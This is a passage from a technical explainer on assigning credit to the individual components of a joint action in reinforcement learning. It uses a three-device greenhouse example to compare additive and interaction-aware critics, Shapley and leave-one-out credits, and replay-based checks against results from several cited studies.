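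A monotone critic is more flexible. It can represent the pipe that earns 12 only when all three taps are open, because opening a tap never lowers the reward. But it can't represent a component that raises the reward in one context and lowers it in another, as every device in the greenhouse does. For example, the electric heater adds 9 when nothing else is on and subtracts 3 when the other two devices are on.

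A critic can account for nearly all of the variation in value and still be wrong about the one difference that decides the action. The best monotone fit accounts for about 96% of the variation, but it gives AC and ABC the same value, 12.5. Its credit for the electric heater when the other two devices are on is therefore 0 instead of −3, so the controller has no reason to leave the heater off.

### When a sum is good enough

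Tang and colleagues prove that an additive critic can represent the action values exactly if the task behaves like several separate tasks running side by side. This requires three things:

- Each component affects only its own part of the situation.
- The reward is a sum of separate rewards, one for each part.
- The policy sets each component by looking only at that component's part.

The third condition is easy to overlook. For example, a controller might run two separate greenhouses with one heater each. If it later decides whether to heat the second greenhouse by checking the temperature in the first, the heaters' effects on future reward can interact, even though no warm air passes between the buildings.

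None of these conditions is necessary. Tang and colleagues construct a task that breaks all three but still has additive values. They also derive a condition that is necessary, but checking it requires knowing exactly how the environment works.

An additive critic can choose the right action even when its values are inexact. In one example from Tang and colleagues, two components are worth 1 each alone and 2 + β together, where β is their interaction. The best additive fit picks the best action whenever β is at least −1, meaning the pair is worth at least as much as either component alone. The greenhouse heaters don't meet this condition, because they are worth 10 and 9 alone but only 8 together. In a medical example, Tang and colleagues describe two drugs that each raise blood pressure alone but lower it in combination. They advise against an additive critic in such cases, unless the designer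 adds a term for the interaction.

### Critics that represent interactions

The most direct remedy is to add terms for groups of components to the critic. Tavakoli and colleagues' action hypergraph networks do this for groups up to a maximum size, called the *rank*, which the designer chooses. At rank 1 the critic is additive, at rank 2 it also has a term for every pair, and at full rank it can represent any interaction. The greenhouse has no three-way interaction, so a rank-2 critic could match all eight values exactly. With 20 on/off devices, a rank-2 critic would need 800 outputs, compared with 40 for an additive critic and more than a million for one with a separate output for every joint action.

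Tavakoli and colleagues tested critics of different ranks on prediction problems with three components, each with 5, 10 or 20 settings. Raising the rank always reduced the final error. The full-rank critic also learned faster than a plain table of values, although both could represent every interaction. It could first learn the single-component terms, which many joint actions share, and then use the terms for larger groups to correct them. Credits should come from the difference between two total estimates, not from the individual terms, because different sets of terms can produce the same totals.

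*BraVE* (Branch Value Estimation; Landers, Killian and colleagues, 2024) uses a network that takes a complete joint action as input instead of using separate terms, so its estimate for the electric heater can depend on what else is running. To avoid scoring every joint action, the method searches a tree. It starts with every component at a default setting, then fixes one component at a time. At each step, the network estimates the value of the current joint action and the best value available down each branch. The search follows the branch with the highest estimate and stops when no branch has a higher estimate than the current action.

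With accurate estimates, the search would find the best combination in the greenhouse, which is the gas heater with the fan. Combinations with the gas heater are worth at most 14, and those without it at most 9, so the search would switch the gas heater on. It would then leave the electric heater off and switch on the fan. If the electric heater alone were worth 11, a method that added the most helpful device at each step would start with it and miss the best combination. The search would still find that combination, because it compares the best value each branch can lead to instead of the immediate gain.

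Landers and colleagues tested BraVE on a simulated grid with up to 11 dimensions and five positions along each. The agent can activate any set of moves at once, such as "up" and "left". Opposite moves cancel, and some combinations lead into pits. At each step, the agent receives a penalty equal to its distance from the goal. The penalty for falling into a pit is ten times the distance between start and goal. The training data came from a program that chose the best action 10% of the time and otherwise moved at random.

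They compared BraVE with an additive critic based on the method of Tang and colleagues. Without pits, the two did about equally well in small versions of the task. With 65,536 joint actions, BraVE's average return was −8.2 and the additive critic's was −24.4. The gap grew when they added pits to the inner cells of that grid:

| Inner cells with pits | BraVE | Additive critic |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −19.0 | −78.4 |
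| 25% | −42.9 | −178.6 |
| 50% | −54.8 | −902.6 |
| 100% | −41.6 | −1131.4 |

The additive critic clearly failed. All runs had the same return, exactly 100 times the distance from start to goal, which is what an agent would get by standing still for 100 steps. Falling into a pit on the first move would have given a penalty of only about 113. The additive agent had probably learned to stay where it was, so the size of the last figure depended on the length of the run.

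An additive critic can fail even when there are few joint actions. In a two-dimensional grid with 25 cells, five pits and only 16 joint actions, the additive critic scored −531.5, while BraVE scored −7.5. Landers and colleagues explain that the additive critic takes the value of "up" from one next cell and the value of "left" from another, although the combined move leads to a third cell. Training uses these estimates as targets for earlier steps, so the errors can grow with each update.

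Landers and colleagues also trained an ordinary network that gave every recorded joint action its own output. It could represent interactions and updated values by the same rule as BraVE, but it had no tree and failed to learn a good policy. Being able to represent interactions was therefore not enough, and some of BraVE's success must come from the search and the way it shares what it learns between branches. They also designed the grid benchmark themselves, to be hard for methods that ignore interactions.

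BraVE's estimates aren't ideal for measuring credit either. To keep the agent close to its data, the training target multiplies the estimated return by a constant and subtracts a penalty when the next chosen action differs from the recorded one, so the difference between two estimates isn't purely a difference in expected return. The search also excludes any combination missing from the data. If no record includes the gas heater without the fan, the critic hasn't been trained directly on one of the two values needed to calculate the fan's credit.

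Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Q-function Decomposition with Intervention Semantics for Factored Action Spaces*, study tasks where each component directly changes a different part of the situation, but the parts may interact later. They learn a value for each component and combine these values with another network. In a simple movement task, their best combining network had two layers with no nonlinear step between them. Two such layers still compute a weighted sum, so this critic was additive too, and its advantage can't have come from representing interactions. The action components were horizontal and vertical movement, so there may have been little interaction to represent.

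Another approach models the interactions in the policy. In *SAINT* (Landers, Killian and colleagues, 2025), the policy's representations of the components influence one another before the policy chooses an action. The standard training procedure uses a critic that estimates only V(s). This critic can help train a policy that coordinates the action's components well, but it can't provide credits for the individual components.

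### The case for leaving interactions out

An additive critic is easy to read because three numbers and a constant show how it values all eight greenhouse actions. Its credits are also better defined than the terms of a critic with groups. Moving a constant from one device's term to another's changes neither the totals nor the difference between each device's "on" and "off" values. *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one value function per parameter in this way, and notes that each captures only that parameter's marginal contribution.

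Ignoring interactions also doesn't always hurt performance. Flavin and Sen compared 220 combinations of learning algorithms, action types and ways of splitting up the action, across four small environments. Policies that chose each component based on the earlier ones reached the highest performance but needed more computation. Simpler networks, with a shared core and a separate branch for each component, best balanced performance against computation. In simple single-agent tasks, monotone mixing did not improve on a shared core alone.

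The strongest argument for additive critics is that they need less data. Tang and colleagues tested this in a simulator of sepsis patients, where the agent could give or withhold antibiotics, drugs that raise blood pressure, and mechanical ventilation, so there were eight joint actions, as in the greenhouse. Antibiotics and the blood-pressure drugs both affect blood pressure, so the conditions for an exact sum didn't fully hold.

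When the training data came from random treatment, the additive critic led to better policies with fewer than 5,000 simulated patients. With more data, the critic that valued all eight combinations separately caught up and eventually overtook it. More data reduces the effect of chance on both critics, but it can't remove the additive critic's error from ignoring interactions. The additive critic's advantage was largest when the data rarely or never included the best treatment, because it could estimate that treatment's value from its parts.

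They also used the records of 19,287 intensive-care patients to choose doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs. On a scale where 100 means that every patient survives for 48 hours, the additive critic's policy had an estimated score of 91.6, compared with 90.3 for the clinicians. The policy's score was estimated from past records, without treating anyone. Its standard error was 2.1, so the difference isn't good evidence that the policy would beat clinicians. The policy without the additive structure almost never chose more than 500 mL of fluid, a dose typically used for critically ill patients. The additive critic's policy and the clinicians chose such doses more often.

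A critic that leads to better decisions with little data doesn't necessarily give better credits. Suppose the grower runs each of the eight combinations for the same number of nights, and each night's return includes normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. To estimate the electric heater's effect when the other two devices are running, we can compare only ABC with AC, or we can fit the additive critic, which uses all the nights.

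After one night of each combination, the typical (root-mean-square) error is 14.1 for the direct comparison and 9.3 for the additive critic. The additive critic's error remains lower until the fifth night of each, when the direct comparison becomes more accurate. For the fan, whose additive credit is too small but has the right sign, the additive critic remains more accurate for 23 nights.

For the electric heater, however, even the smaller error is misleading. After one night of each combination, the additive credit has the wrong sign about 66% of the time, compared with 42% for the direct comparison. After 25 nights, the direct comparison's rate falls to 14%, but the additive credit's rises to 98% because the extra data brings it closer to +3.

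## Do estimated credits match what happens when a component is really removed?

A grower could catch the additive critic's mistake about the electric heater by running the greenhouse on two equally cold nights, once with all three devices and once without that heater. The critic predicts a loss of 3 from leaving the heater out, but the grower would gain 3.

Credit estimates come from either querying a learned model, as with the critic, or replaying the system with the component changed, as with the grower. A query takes a fraction of a second and changes nothing in the greenhouse. A replay is slower and sometimes impossible, but it doesn't rely on what a critic has learned about the altered action.

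### Why a critic can be wrong about actions nobody tried

The additive critic failed because it could not represent interactions, but a critic without that restriction can fail too. Suppose the controller has always run the fan when it ran the gas heater, so its records contain no night with the gas heater alone. Two critics might both be right about every recorded night and value the gas heater with the fan (AC) at 14, but one might value the gas heater alone at 10 and the other at 17. The first would give the fan a credit of +4 and the second −3, and the records cannot show which credit is right.

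As with Moghaddasi's wildfire critics, a high score for predicting returns does not rule out large errors in the credits, because much of the variation in returns may have nothing to do with the components. Suppose the weather raises or lowers the value of all eight joint actions by the same amount, with a standard deviation of about 14, and the controller runs each joint action equally often. A critic that predicted the weather's effect perfectly but left out the devices would account for 90% of the variation in value and give every device zero credit.

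An agent that picks the joint action with the highest estimate will also tend to pick one that the critic overrates, so errors don't average out over the actions it chooses, and the leave-one-out credits for those actions will tend to be too high. If the agent carries out the action, the lower-than-predicted return can correct the estimate, but an agent that learns only from old records never gets that correction.

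Beechey and Şimşek (2025) faced the same problem in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* when they estimated the return of an agent that temporarily cannot observe some features of its state. Their estimates converged faster when they reused the normal agent's stored experience than when they collected new experience. But they point out that reuse works only if the stored experience covers the states that matter for the altered agent.

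### Replaying the same moment

A replay carries out the altered action instead of extrapolating its effect. The original and altered runs have to start from the same state, including parts the agent cannot see. Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, do this for a language model that answers questions by searching for passages, reading them and checking claims. Their saved states include the tools' internal counters, which search index was in use and the state of the random-number generators. The agent still sees only the history it had when the state was saved, and the same fixed policy finishes both runs.

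Some systems, such as a patient or the recipient of an email, can't be returned to an earlier state. Meng and colleagues say that live services and irreversible actions need isolation or an emulator. An emulator is a model of the system, so its errors would carry over into the credits.

Chance also makes individual replays noisy. If the return of each run has standard deviation σ and the two runs in a pair have correlation ρ, the average difference over M pairs has variance

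2σ²(1 − ρ) / M.

Suppose the greenhouse's returns have a standard deviation of 10. We would need 200 pairs of independent nights to measure the fan's effect of 4 with a standard error of 1. If both runs in a pair had the same weather and this raised their correlation to 0.9, we would need only 20 pairs. Simulations use shared random seeds for this purpose, but Guo and colleagues warn that matching seeds does not make a language model's computations on GPUs fully repeatable.

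### How many evaluations a credit needs

Computing leave-one-out credits for m components takes m + 1 evaluations, one for the whole action and one with each component missing. Computing exact Shapley credits takes 2ᵐ − 1, one for every group of components except the empty group, whose value we can set to zero. Going from five components to 20 raises the number of evaluations from 6 to 21 for leave-one-out and from 31 to 1,048,575 for Shapley.

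A fast critic may make evaluating every group practical, but replays rarely do. In *TRACER*, which trims the tool outputs that a data-analysis agent keeps in its working text, one run of the agent takes 30 to 180 seconds, and the program handles up to 16 outputs at a time. If the runs were done one after another, the 17 needed for leave-one-out credits would take 8.5 to 51 minutes, and running all 65,535 groups once would take 23 to 137 days.

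*Permutation sampling* estimates Shapley credits with fewer evaluations. We draw a random order, add the components one at a time, and record how much each one changes the value. In the greenhouse, the order "electric heater, gas heater, fan" gives contributions of 9, −1 and 3. We average each component's contributions over many random orders. As Cheng and colleagues explain, the expected value of this average is the exact Shapley credit, and a group that comes up more than once needs to be scored only once. For 20 components, 100 orders take at most 2,000 evaluations.

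The estimates have some sampling error. The electric heater's contribution has a standard deviation of 5.7 across the six possible orders, so the average over 100 random orders would typically be off by about 0.6. Halving that error would take four times as many orders.

When components interact only in pairs, averaging the contributions from one order and its reverse is a much faster way to get the exact Shapley credits. The reverse of the order above is "fan, gas heater, electric heater", with contributions of 0, 14 and −3. Averaging the two orders gives 6.5 for the gas heater, 3 for the electric heater and 1.5 for the fan, which are the Shapley credits. This works because the component that joins later gets the pair's whole interaction, so over the two orders each component gets half on average. For 20 components, this takes only 39 evaluations.

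The shortcut is no longer exact when three components interact at once. For the pipe that earns 12 only when all three taps are open, averaging over one order and its reverse would give 6 to the first tap, 6 to the last and nothing to the middle one, while the Shapley credits are 4 each. A program would have to average over more orders to get close to those values.

More sampling does not make the values themselves more accurate. If they come from a critic, the average approaches the Shapley credits implied by the critic's estimates, which may be far from those of the real greenhouse.

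### Learning to predict the credits

Sampling has to start afresh in every state. FastSVERL, the method of Beechey and Şimşek, instead trains a network that outputs the credits for any state in one pass. This is called *amortising* the calculation, because the cost of training is spread over all later explanations. FastSVERL credits features of the state, such as the outdoor temperature, but we can illustrate its training procedure with the components of the greenhouse:

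1. Draw a state and a random group of components, such as the gas heater and the fan.
2. Add up the network's current credits for that group.
3. Compare the sum with the group's value minus the value of nothing, which here is 14.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the squared gap.

The network converges to the closest additive fit, which gives the Shapley credits under the method's weighting of the groups. A final adjustment then divides any shortfall from the correct total equally among the credits. If the network gave credits of 6, 3.5 and 1, the sum would be 10.5 instead of 11, and each credit would rise by about 0.17.

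Beechey and Şimşek checked the method on a small code-breaking game with eight features and 53 states, where they could compute the exact answers. The mean squared error fell below 0.01. The credits were less accurate when a second network estimated the value of each group, because its errors passed into the credits. Replacing that network with a single random sample for each training example removed this source of error and halved the total training time.

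The largest game had 36 features and at least 280 billion states. Training still converged in about as many updates as in the two smaller games of this series. But nobody can compute the exact credits for a game of that size, so a low training error shows only that the credits fit the second network's estimates, which may themselves be wrong.

Learned credits can also become outdated while the agent is still learning. When the explanation networks received only one or two updates for each update of the agent, their errors rose sharply as the agent improved, but the errors stayed relatively low with 10 or 50 updates. A greenhouse display that used such a network could show credits that reflect last month's policy instead of the current one.

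Guo and colleagues compared the predictions of their memory-selection model with 1,041 pairs of real replays from 45 simulated household tasks. In 86.9% of the pairs, including the memory record had no measurable effect. The average credit was 0.176 when something had just gone wrong and 0.029 otherwise.

On tasks that the model had not seen in training, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.22 with the measured credits. A rank correlation (Spearman's ρ) is 1 when two lists are in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. Models trained on shuffled credits reached 0.05, so the real model had learned something, but not much. Because many of the measured credits are tied at zero, a model that gives different predictions to tied records could not score above about 0.59, even if its ordering were otherwise perfect. The score of 0.22 is still far below that limit, so Guo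 and colleagues use the predictions as a practical guide to ranking rather than as exact values.

### Correcting predictions with a few replays

Predictions are cheap but biased, while replays are unbiased but expensive. Meng and colleagues combine them. Their method predicts a credit d for every decision, replays a randomly chosen few, and corrects the predictions for those:

credit = d + (S / q)(D − d)

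Here q is the probability of choosing the decision for replay, S is 1 if it was chosen and 0 if not, and D is the difference the replay measured. Dividing by q makes each correction larger to compensate for the decisions that were not replayed.

Suppose the critic predicts a credit of 2 for the fan, the real effect is 4, and we replay one night in four. The credit stays at 2 on the nights we don't replay and becomes 2 + 4 × (4 − 2) = 10 on the nights we do. Neither value is correct, but the average credit is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4, which equals the real effect.

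This is useful for training, where the errors average out over many updates. It would be a poor way to explain one night to a grower, who would see either 2 or 10. The variance of the corrected credit is

σ² / q + (1/q − 1)(d − Δ)²,

where Δ is the true credit and σ² is the variance of the replayed difference. A better prediction shrinks the second term but not the first, so even a perfect predictor would leave the noise of the replays.

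The correction works on average only if the predictor is fixed before the replays used to correct it. Meng and colleagues draw the alternative using only what was known before the decision. If the alternative depended on the action it was compared with, a bad action could look good next to a worse alternative.

They tested the estimates in a small artificial environment where they could list every possible future and compute the exact credits. Across 2,000 decision points, the root-mean-square error was 0.116 for the predictions alone and 0.067 after correction. The method credits successive decisions, but its formula needs only a prediction and a replay, so it could also credit the parts of one joint action.

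When resources are too limited to replay every decision, one also has to choose which to replay. Meng and colleagues replay a decision with probability proportional to the square root of w/c, where c measures the resources the replay uses, and w is large when the prediction is likely to be wrong and the decision strongly influences the training update. For the same w, a replay that uses four times the resources therefore gets half the probability, within set limits. This rule reduced the squared error in the training update by 7% compared with choosing replays uniformly. But uniform replay gave slightly more accurate credits, with an error of 0.065, so a replay schedule designed for training isn't necessarily the best one for explaining decisions.

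Ben-Gal and Tong also give a rule for allocating exact counterfactual evaluations when the error levels are known. For their router teams, they show that one can estimate the effect of removing a model without rerunning anything if the router's probabilities are known. In their two-model example, the router picks model 2 one time in five, but would always pick it if model 1 were absent. Multiplying the reward by 5 when the router picks model 2, and counting zero otherwise, therefore gives the right average for the team without model 1.

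These estimates can be very noisy. When both answers are correct, model 1's credit should be 0, but the estimate is 1 − 0 = 1 four times out of five and 1 − 5 = −4 one time in five. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 2. If the router never picked model 2, there would be no rewards to reweight, just as we could not learn from the greenhouse records what the gas heater does without the fan.

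### Restoring one tool output

*TRACER* directly tests learned credits against replays. Its agent answers business questions for an e-commerce company by searching documents, querying databases, checking permissions and looking up dates. Whenever the agent's working text exceeds a limit, the policy keeps 5% to 100% of each tool's output. Cutting too much can force the agent to call the tool again, which may use more text than the cut saved.

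A small network, the outcome model, predicts these consequences. It takes a description of the question and of every tool output, including the share kept, so it can represent interactions between outputs. It predicts how many times the agent will call each tool again and how much text the whole session will use. The predicted cost is

Ĉ = 0.1 × (repeated calls) + 0.6 × tanh(½ × T / T₀),

where T is the predicted amount of text and T₀ is the average amount when the agent keeps everything. The function tanh levels off for large values, so one enormous session cannot dominate the cost.

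Each credit also needs a predicted cost with the tool's output kept in full. This prediction involves some extrapolation, because the outcome model was trained on runs in which the policy was trimming the outputs. The runs in which the agent kept everything were used only to set T₀ and other baselines.

To check the predictions, the researchers took saved states from runs not used for training. For each tool output, they ran the agent onwards with the policy's chosen shares, then again with that output restored in full and the other shares unchanged. They used the same three random seeds for both versions and averaged the differences in cost. They repeated the test for three ways of shortening text: cutting it off, summarising it, and dropping the clauses most predictable to a language model.

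| Shortening method | Rank correlation | Signs right | Top three found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off | 0.64 | 83% | 80% |
| Summarising | 0.73 | 88% | 86% |
| Dropping predictable clauses | 0.61 | 80% | 81% |
| All three | 0.66 | 84% | 82% |

"Signs right" is the share of cases where the model correctly predicted whether restoring the output would lower or raise the cost. "Top three found" is the share of the three most consequential outputs that the model also ranked in its top three. These results are much better than those for the memory records. They may understate the predictions' accuracy, because with three seeds there is still some noise in the measured differences.

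The percentages look less impressive when compared with guessing. A typical task uses five to ten tool calls. If a state contains five outputs, a random choice of three would find 60% of the top three on average, or 30% with ten outputs. To judge the sign predictions, we would need to know how often restoring an output lowers the cost. If it did so 80% of the time, always predicting a lower cost would be right 80% of the time.

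The cost also leaves out whether the agent answered correctly. The outcome model predicts success, but that prediction is not part of Ĉ. If the policy cuts a sales figure and the agent confidently gives a wrong answer without calling the database again, the cut counts as harmless by this measure.

The test restored outputs one at a time and never removed any. It therefore supports claims such as "keeping this table in full would have saved a repeated query", but it doesn't show what would happen if the table were missing altogether or if two outputs were restored together. If two outputs contain the same table, restoring either one may prevent the repeated query, but restoring both would not save a second query. The outcome model might predict this correctly, but nobody has checked. Outsiders can't easily check because the released code doesn't include the company's agent, its data or the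 trained models.

### Replaying all 31 groups of queries

Cheng and colleagues used a fixed evaluator during training to estimate the value of all 31 non-empty combinations of their five search queries. The live system ranks the advertisements that the queries find and runs an auction. The evaluator ranks the advertisements from all five queries once, then scores each smaller combination by removing the advertisements that its queries did not find. Reusing this ranking is fast, but it may miss changes in the ranking that removing a query would cause.

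The researchers checked the evaluator by replaying the auction itself. They chose 1,200 requests before seeing any results and replayed all 31 groups three times for each request, or seven times for 50 of the requests, for a total of 117,800 replays. They used the median result for each group as the standard, and compared the evaluator with it on the 1,171 requests for which the evaluator had matching values.

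In the replays, 64.4% of the 11,710 query pairs had a negative interaction, 7.4% had a positive one and 28.2% had none. In 330 requests, the full set of five queries had no value, but in 103 of those at least one smaller group had some. Removing queries would apparently have helped in those 103 requests, although chance may explain some of them, because replays vary and each request has 30 smaller groups to check.

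The evaluator predicted the correct sign for 92% of the pair interactions, but about 90% of the nonzero interactions were negative, so always predicting a negative one would have done nearly as well on those pairs. It was much worse at predicting the include-exclude difference, which is the basic measurement behind every credit. When adding a query really changed the value, the evaluator predicted the correct direction only 59.25% of the time.

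Its accuracy depended on how many other queries were already present:

| Other queries present | Signs right | Median cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 63% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 56% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 53% | 0.22 |
| 4 | 54% | 0.13 |

The cosine compares the five estimated credits for a request with the five replayed ones, after subtracting each set's average. It is 1 if the two sets are then proportional, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. The 98% in the first row is not evidence that the evaluator is accurate, because a first query can never make the replayed value negative. Excluding that row, the evaluator was only slightly better than a coin toss.

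Only the bottom row addresses this section's question, because it shows leave-one-out credit, the effect of removing one of the five queries the model wrote. Measured by cosine, the evaluator also did worst on this row. This is probably because the removed query often adds little to what the other four found, so even a small error in the estimated value with or without it can reverse the sign of the difference. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that the evaluator predicted the sign at close to chance for the smallest differences and better for larger ones.

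### Does a better credit rule help?

Cheng and colleagues next compared four credit rules. They computed each rule's credits from the evaluator and measured how closely these matched the Shapley credits from the replays. They also tried a second evaluator, which ranks the advertisements again for every group:

| Credit rule | Saved ranking | New ranking for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley | 0.424 | 0.601 |
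| Singleton | 0.388 | 0.603 |
| Banzhaf | 0.380 | 0.598 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.227 | 0.280 |

Shapley credit beat singleton credit by 0.036 (95% confidence interval 0.004 to 0.068) with the saved ranking, but had no advantage with a new ranking for each group. Changing the evaluator improved the match far more than changing the credit rule did. Singleton credit also needs only six scores, compared with 31 for Shapley credit, so limited computing time might be better used on a more accurate evaluator.

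The comparison favours Shapley credit because the standard is a set of Shapley credits. Leave-one-out credit would score poorly even with a perfect evaluator, since it measures something else. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the test shows how well each rule reproduces their chosen way of sharing out value, and does not establish a neutral "true" credit.

They also tested whether Shapley credit did better only because it averages many noisy estimates. They built artificial data in which the queries did not interact but the evaluator made errors copied from real requests. Shapley credit did worse than singleton credit on these data, so this kind of error does not explain its advantage. If Shapley credit did better because it captures interactions, its advantage might be expected to grow as interactions became stronger, but it did not.

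Even in the best result with the saved ranking, an advertiser who asked which query had contributed most would usually get the wrong answer. The query with the highest Shapley credit was the same under the evaluator and the replays in only 33% of requests. Picking one of the five queries at random would be right about 20% of the time.

### How far to trust the replay

Replaying the same group of queries can give different results, so some of the disagreements we have blamed on the evaluator may come from the replay. When Cheng and colleagues split the replays into halves for the requests with seven replays, the two halves agreed on the sign of a nonzero difference only about 77% of the time, which means no evaluator could be expected to match the replays perfectly.

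Noise in the replays was not the main problem, however. Averaging seven replays instead of using one reduced the noise by a factor of about 2.6, as expected for independent errors, but the evaluator's signs did not become more accurate. If noise had been making a good evaluator look inaccurate, its agreement with the replays should have improved.

Even a repeatable replay can measure the wrong thing. This one adds up the expected revenue from the advertisements that win the auction, which are not necessarily the ones that users see. Cheng and colleagues compared replayed values with the value that the live system had earned on the same searches in the past. Among the 1,438 requests with a positive replayed value, the rank correlation was 0.35. A very high figure was unlikely, because the past values had an average rank correlation of only 0.43 between different dates. The live system had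 also used different queries, so the comparison cannot confirm how removing a particular query would have changed the system's earnings.

The replay's results depended on the user and location attached to each search. When the researchers replaced these with another request's, the share of requests with a positive value fell from 40.6% to 32.7%. But among requests with a positive value in both versions, using the correct user and location did not clearly improve the match with past earnings.

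Finally, the replay removes a query only after the model has written all five. The model writes them in sequence, so an early query may influence the later ones. If the model had not written a query for "running shoes", it might not have written the next one for "trail running shoes", or it might have used that second query for running shoes instead. Cheng and colleagues state that their credits do not cover this effect. The replay measures what a query added to the finished set, but without that query the model might have written a set that is not among the 31.

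## Do the credits explain why the agent chose the components?

A replay can show what an action would have earned without one of its components, but not why the agent included that component. The fan gets the same replayed credit whether the controller runs it because of its critic's estimates or a fixed rule. To tell whether a credit explains a choice, we have to look at how the agent chooses an action in a given state.

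### Does the agent consult the values?

Some agents choose the action that a critic scores highest. If the greenhouse controller scores all eight joint actions and runs the one with the highest estimate, those estimates cause its choice. When they match the true values, it runs the gas heater and the fan (AC) because 14 is higher than the other seven values. A fan credit of +4 is the correct difference between AC and the gas heater alone, but that is only one of the seven comparisons. It leaves out the closest alternative, running everything, which is worth 11. A Shapley credit averages over many pairs of joint actions, most of which had estimates well below the highest. Even if we calculate it from the controller's own estimates, the controller didn't use the resulting number.

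In many other agents, a separate actor chooses the components, and deleting the critic after training would not change the agent's behaviour. A credit computed from that critic can still correctly reflect the critic's estimates and indicate which way the next training update would push the actor. But suppose the actor learned from an earlier version of the critic to run the fan with a probability of 0.9, and the critic has since learned from more data and now gives the fan a credit of −1. The current credit explains only how that probability would change if training continued.

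An agent can also learn without a critic, for example by copying a human grower or by repeating what it did in trial runs with high returns. We can still train a critic on the agent's records afterwards and use it to compute credits, which may be good estimates of each device's effect. If the agent learned from returns, a device's real effect may also help explain why training favoured using it. But if the agent copied a grower who ran the fan out of habit, even a perfectly accurate credit does not explain why the agent runs it.

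To test whether an agent uses its critic to choose actions, we can change the critic's estimate for one joint action and let the agent choose again in the same state. If we lower the estimate for AC from 14 to 7, a controller that picks the action with the highest estimate will switch to running all the components, while a controller with a separate actor will keep running AC.

### From differences in value to probabilities

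For one kind of policy, the link between credits and choices is exact. Suppose the policy chooses each joint action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/t):

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/t) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/t)

The sum runs over all joint actions b. The *temperature* t sets how random the policy is. When t is close to zero, the policy almost always takes the best action, and when t is very large, it chooses almost uniformly.

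Now compare two joint actions that differ only in component i, with the other components forming the context K. The sum cancels when we divide one probability by the other, and taking logarithms gives

log [π(K with i) / π(K)] = [Q(s, K with i) − Q(s, K)] / t = Δᵢ(K) / t.

The left-hand side is the *log-odds* of including i, given that the rest of the action is K. It is zero when inclusion is as likely as exclusion, and positive when inclusion is more likely. So the log-odds of including a component equal its include-exclude difference divided by the temperature. With t = 2, the fan's four contexts give:

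| Other devices on | Fan's difference | Log-odds | Probability of running the fan |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| gas heater | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| electric heater | −1 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| both heaters | 3 | 1.5 | 0.82 |

Similarly, adding the electric heater to AC lowers the value by 3, so the policy adds it with a probability of only 0.18.

Some training methods aim for a policy of roughly this form, using a value function that also rewards randomness. When a policy has this form, we can check credits against behaviour by counting choices. For example, if a critic wrongly values AC at 12, the fan's difference beside the gas heater is only 2, and a policy based on that critic would run the fan 73% of the time instead of 88%.

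One such count is not enough if we don't know the policy's temperature t, because a policy based on the true difference of 4 would also run the fan 73% of the time if t were 4. A second context can separate the two explanations. When the gas heater and the fan are on (AC), the policy based on the faulty critic would add the electric heater with probability 0.38, and the policy based on the true values with t = 4 would add it with probability 0.32. Telling these apart would take a few hundred such nights.

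Even a perfect match would show only that the policy behaves as if it used those values, because an actor trained to copy the policy's choices would have the same log-odds without calculating any values.

### When the policy draws each component separately

When an action has many components, designers often use an actor that outputs one probability for each component and samples the components independently. The fan then has the same probability of being on whether or not the gas heater is on. But the formula requires the fan's log-odds to be 0, 2, −0.5 and 1.5 in its four contexts, and no single probability can match all four. An independent policy can satisfy the formula only if each component's include-exclude difference is the same in every context, which means that the components don't interact.

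We can work out what the best independent policy would do instead. The exp(Q/t) policy is the one that maximises the expected value plus t times the *entropy*, a measure of how random the policy is. Let us maximise the same quantity using only independent draws. If pᵢ is the probability of including component i, and we keep the other probabilities fixed, the part that depends on pᵢ is

pᵢ × (average of Δᵢ) + t × (entropy of the draw for i).

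Setting the derivative to zero gives

log [pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)] = (average of Δᵢ) / t,

where the average is over the contexts that the policy itself produces. The single difference in the earlier formula has become an average.

With t = 2, the solution for the greenhouse runs the gas heater with probability 0.997, the electric heater with probability 0.20 and the fan with probability 0.87. The fan's average difference is 3.8 because the gas heater is nearly always on. On the rare nights when the policy draws the electric heater but not the gas heater, the fan lowers the value by 1, yet the policy still runs it 87% of the time. A leave-one-out credit of −1 would be the correct measure of the fan's effect on such a night, but the policy's probability of running the fan reflects the average of 3.8. The Shapley credit of 1.5 doesn't match the policy's behaviour either, because it gives far more weight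 to contexts without the gas heater than the policy does.

### When an early choice influences later ones

A policy can also choose its components in sequence, as the query-writing model of Cheng and colleagues does. The greenhouse controller, for example, could set the gas heater first, then the electric heater, then the fan. If each choice can depend on the earlier ones, such a policy can reproduce the exp(Q/t) probabilities exactly.

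With t = 2, the policy switches the gas heater on with a probability of 0.91. The log-odds are about 2.35, and multiplying them by t gives 4.7, so at this first step the policy behaves as if the gas heater were worth 4.7. When the finished action is AC, however, the gas heater's leave-one-out credit is 14. The credit is much larger because it compares AC with running the fan alone, which this policy would hardly ever do. If the gas heater stays off, the probability of switching on the electric heater rises from 0.19 to 0.99. The resulting joint actions have an average value of 8.5, which is 5.5 less than the value of AC.

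All these numbers are correct. The gas heater adds 14 to the value of the finished action if everything else stays the same. Choosing to leave it off would lower the value by 5.5 on average, because the controller would then make different later choices. An explanation of the controller's first choice has to account for those later choices, so holding them fixed gives the wrong answer.

The fan doesn't have this problem because the controller sets it last. Its log-odds are 2 when the gas heater is on and the electric heater is off, as its leave-one-out credit of 4 implies. For such a sequential policy, leave-one-out credits therefore match the last choice but not necessarily the earlier ones. To measure an early component's influence, we would have to change it at the point where the policy chose it and let the policy make the remaining choices again.

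### Behaviour, outcomes and predictions

A similar confusion between values and choices arose in research on crediting features of the state. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, criticised earlier work that explained an agent by calculating Shapley values for its value function. They argued that these Shapley values show how each feature changes the predicted return, but don't account for the fact that an agent without the feature might act differently and so earn a different return.

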